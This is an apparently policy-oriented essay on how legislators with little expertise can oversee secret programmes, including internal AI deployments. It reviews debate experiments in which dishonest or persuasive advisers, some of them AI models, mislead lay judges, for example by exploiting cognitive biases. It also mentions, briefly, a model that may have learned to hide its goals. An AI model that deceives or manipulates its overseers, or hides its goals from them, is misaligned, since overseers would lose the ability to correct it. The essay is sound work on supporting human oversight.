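Unlike Goldman's novice, who already knows that two experts disagree, the overseer of a large agency first has to find out where there is anything to disagree about. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways of doing this, police patrols and fire alarms. On a police patrol, Congress inspects some of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for trouble. With fire alarms, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups find out what an agency is doing and complain, and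 then looks into the complaints. They argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, which use much less of its resources, so a Congress that carries out few inspections may not be neglecting its duty.

Alarms also solve much of the expertise problem. A pesticide manufacturer employs chemists who will read a new pesticide rule closely, and in its complaint it will explain exactly what they think is wrong. The legislator has to judge the complaint but doesn't have to find the problem. An alarm still isn't enough by itself because, as Hall and Miler (2008) point out, individual legislators sometimes have to decide to intervene.

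Secrecy prevents most of these alarms from going off. The people whose phone records the NSA collected could not complain about the alert list, because they did not know that the list or the database existed. A model in internal deployment has no outside users to complain about it, and classifying the work stops most of the developer's staff from speaking out. A few alarms still work, as when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. But a legislator can infer very little from a lack of complaints about a secret programme, though it would be at least mildly reassuring for a public one.

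Overseers must then rely on patrols, which require more expertise because nobody has pointed out the flaw beforehand. Random sampling helps, as Judge Bates found with the NSA's internet transactions, but NSA employees had to examine the sample for him. Overseers of secret programmes therefore need more expertise than other overseers, and fewer people are available to provide it.

### One adviser or two

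As a possible remedy, researchers have tested giving a lay judge a second expert who argues against the first. They mainly want to know how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but the judge's position is much like that of a legislator at a briefing.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Each question had two possible answers. In some sessions, two advisers who had read the story argued for opposite answers. In others, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Advisers could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Nineteen people took part as advisers and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debating team.

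Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of questions but with AI models as the advisers. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after a test phase. Without an adviser, people got 60% of the answers right.

Later researchers used factual subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for several set-ups and asked about scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know much about, such as mirror life, a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules.

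| Experiment | Judges and task | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 participants; stories | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 judges; stories | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 448 sessions of each kind; COVID-19 claims | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Members of the public; unfamiliar science | 48.8% (51.3% beforehand) | 57.6% (41.3% beforehand) |

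Scores were about ten percentage points higher with a second adviser each time, a surprisingly steady result. But the 2026 figures are weaker evidence than they look. The people who heard two advisers started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may just be a return to chance. Judging from the percentages, the groups had roughly 80 and 90 people, few enough that the nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be luck. A score of 57.6% would also be a poor basis for deciding whether to use a dangerous model.

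Michael and colleagues examined why their judges went wrong. Dishonest human advisers misled the judge 40% of the time when they were the only adviser. In 52% of the mistakes with one adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. With two advisers, the opponent could show the judge the missing passage. Sessions with two advisers were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4. But in a quarter of the mistakes with two advisers, the judge had decided after one round, before either adviser could answer the other.

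When Khan and colleagues made a lone adviser more persuasive, their AI judges became less accurate, but making both opponents in a debate more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Agencies send their best briefers to Congress, and a committee that hears from nobody else may be worse off than if the agency had sent less persuasive ones.

The human judges in that experiment were no more accurate when they could question the two advisers than when they only read the transcript. This surprised Khan and colleagues, and it should interest legislators, who place a lot of trust in questioning. An opponent who knows the material may matter more than anything the legislators ask.

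Judges' confidence was a partial guide to whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues excluded answers that a judge was less than 75% sure of, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. But in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% sure after hearing two advisers were right only 88% of the time.

Other results show limits to what a second adviser can do. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that debaters could sway human judges by appealing to common biases. Judges who relied on concrete evidence seemed to be more accurate, but they were still vulnerable to the biases, as were judges who reasoned in other ways. Carro and colleagues note that early experiments with short debates found no benefit, and that debate has not consistently helped when the advisers had no information beyond what the judge had. *Debate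 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found in experiments with AI judges that the critic must be better at the task than the judge, and the judge must verify the critic's claims.

### How far does a story resemble a briefing?

The judges in the story experiments faced part of a legislator's problem, because their advisers had the documents and chose what to reveal. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges saw only about 3.5% of the story on average.

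But a committee would rarely have the help that these judges had. Software guaranteed that the quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues warn that without this a dishonest adviser could make up another version of the story, and a briefer's slide comes with no such guarantee. The opposing adviser had also read everything and wanted to win. In a secret programme, such an adviser would need admission to the compartment and a career that didn't depend on the programme's success. Finally, the judges were given a question with two possible answers, whereas Rockefeller had to work out for himself what to ask.

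The experiments also exaggerate how much an opponent would help with routine briefings, because the lone adviser was wrong half the time. If a real briefer were right 90% of the time, a committee that believed everything would also be right 90% of the time, which is better than the judges did in any of these experiments. An opponent might even talk the committee out of some true claims. The benefit comes in the other 10% of cases, where the committee would otherwise be wrong, and it is largest when a mistake would do serious harm. So it makes sense to reserve briefings with an opponent for the most important decisions.

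A gap in skill may be harder to overcome than a gap in information. The answer is often obvious to a judge who sees the right passage of a story, but a legislator who sees the right passage of a report on reinforcement learning may not understand it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment tested only unequal access to a text, and that on some questions the best arguments on both sides might be too complex for the judge to follow. The science questions that Carro and colleagues asked come closer to testing a gap in knowledge, and their judges were the least accurate.

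### What lay overseers could do

In an opposed briefing, a committee would hear from the programme's briefer and from a second specialist who has the same access to records and whose job is to argue the other side. Both should have to show the original documents behind their claims, and committee staff should check that the quotations are accurate. The members should hear each specialist answer the other before they decide.

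Committee members might also do better to vote before they talk. Carro and colleagues combined judges' answers in groups, giving more weight to confident answers. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When judges discussed the question with each other after a debate, their accuracy hardly changed. A committee has political reasons to deliberate, but its members could first write down their views on the technical question.

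However, an opposed briefing needs two specialists, and even one is hard to find. A single independent critique may provide most of the benefit, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, although the evidence again comes from AI judges. The critic could write it before the hearing, which would suit specialists who can't often come to Washington. Readers had something similar after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports.

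Written predictions would take fewer resources. Before a test or a deployment, the briefer would record what they expect to happen, by when and with what probability, and staff would later check the outcome. The briefer might predict how many incidents a monitor will flag next month, or whether an outside team will get past a safeguard within a week.

Michael and colleagues scored their judges by a rule that would work well here. Apart from a small penalty for long sessions, a judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer. A briefer who gives an event a 90% chance would score −0.15 if it happens and −3.3 if it doesn't. Under this rule, people get the best average score by stating the probabilities they believe.

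A committee wouldn't need a very long record of predictions to judge a briefer. Suppose a briefer makes 20 predictions with 90% confidence and only 13 come true. If the 90% was justified and the predictions were independent, the chance of 13 or fewer coming true is about 1 in 400. The committee would have good reason to discount the briefer's next assurance, whatever it thought of the technical arguments. A briefer could protect a good score by predicting only easy things, so the committee or its critic should choose some of the questions.

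Overseers should also have the right to commission a repeat test from people who did not run the original. In Goldman's terms, a second verdict is worth having if the testers reached it in a different way. Overseers don't need expertise to order the test or to notice that the two teams got very different answers. Explaining the difference usually does require expertise, but by then the overseers know what to ask about.

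The number of checks an overseer needs depends partly on how often people get them wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person doing the checking as fallible and uses two error rates. One is how often a check lets a false claim through, and the other is how often the person makes a mistake in doing the check. Suppose these are 30% and 20%. If every mistake lets the claim through, a false claim survives one check with probability

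0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

An error with a 44% chance of getting past one check has about a 9% chance (0.44³) of getting past three independent checks. Three runs of the same faulty test are not independent, so a second team should choose its own tasks and harness.

### Questions that no lay method answers

These methods all depend on somebody raising the right issue. Two specialists who trained at the same few companies may share an assumption that neither thinks to question, and a debate between them wouldn't expose it. Before OpenAI's audit, for example, two specialists might both have vouched for SWE-bench Pro. Repeating a test won't help either if both teams leave out the same kind of task.

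A lay overseer also can't judge how strongly technical evidence supports a conclusion. Two honest specialists might disagree about whether a weak training pressure had taught a model to hide its goals. The committee could hear both and look into their interests and past predictions. If the two seemed about equally credible, it still would not know which was right, and there might be no way to repeat the test. The members could decide how much risk to accept in the meantime, but without a reliable estimate of how large the risk was.
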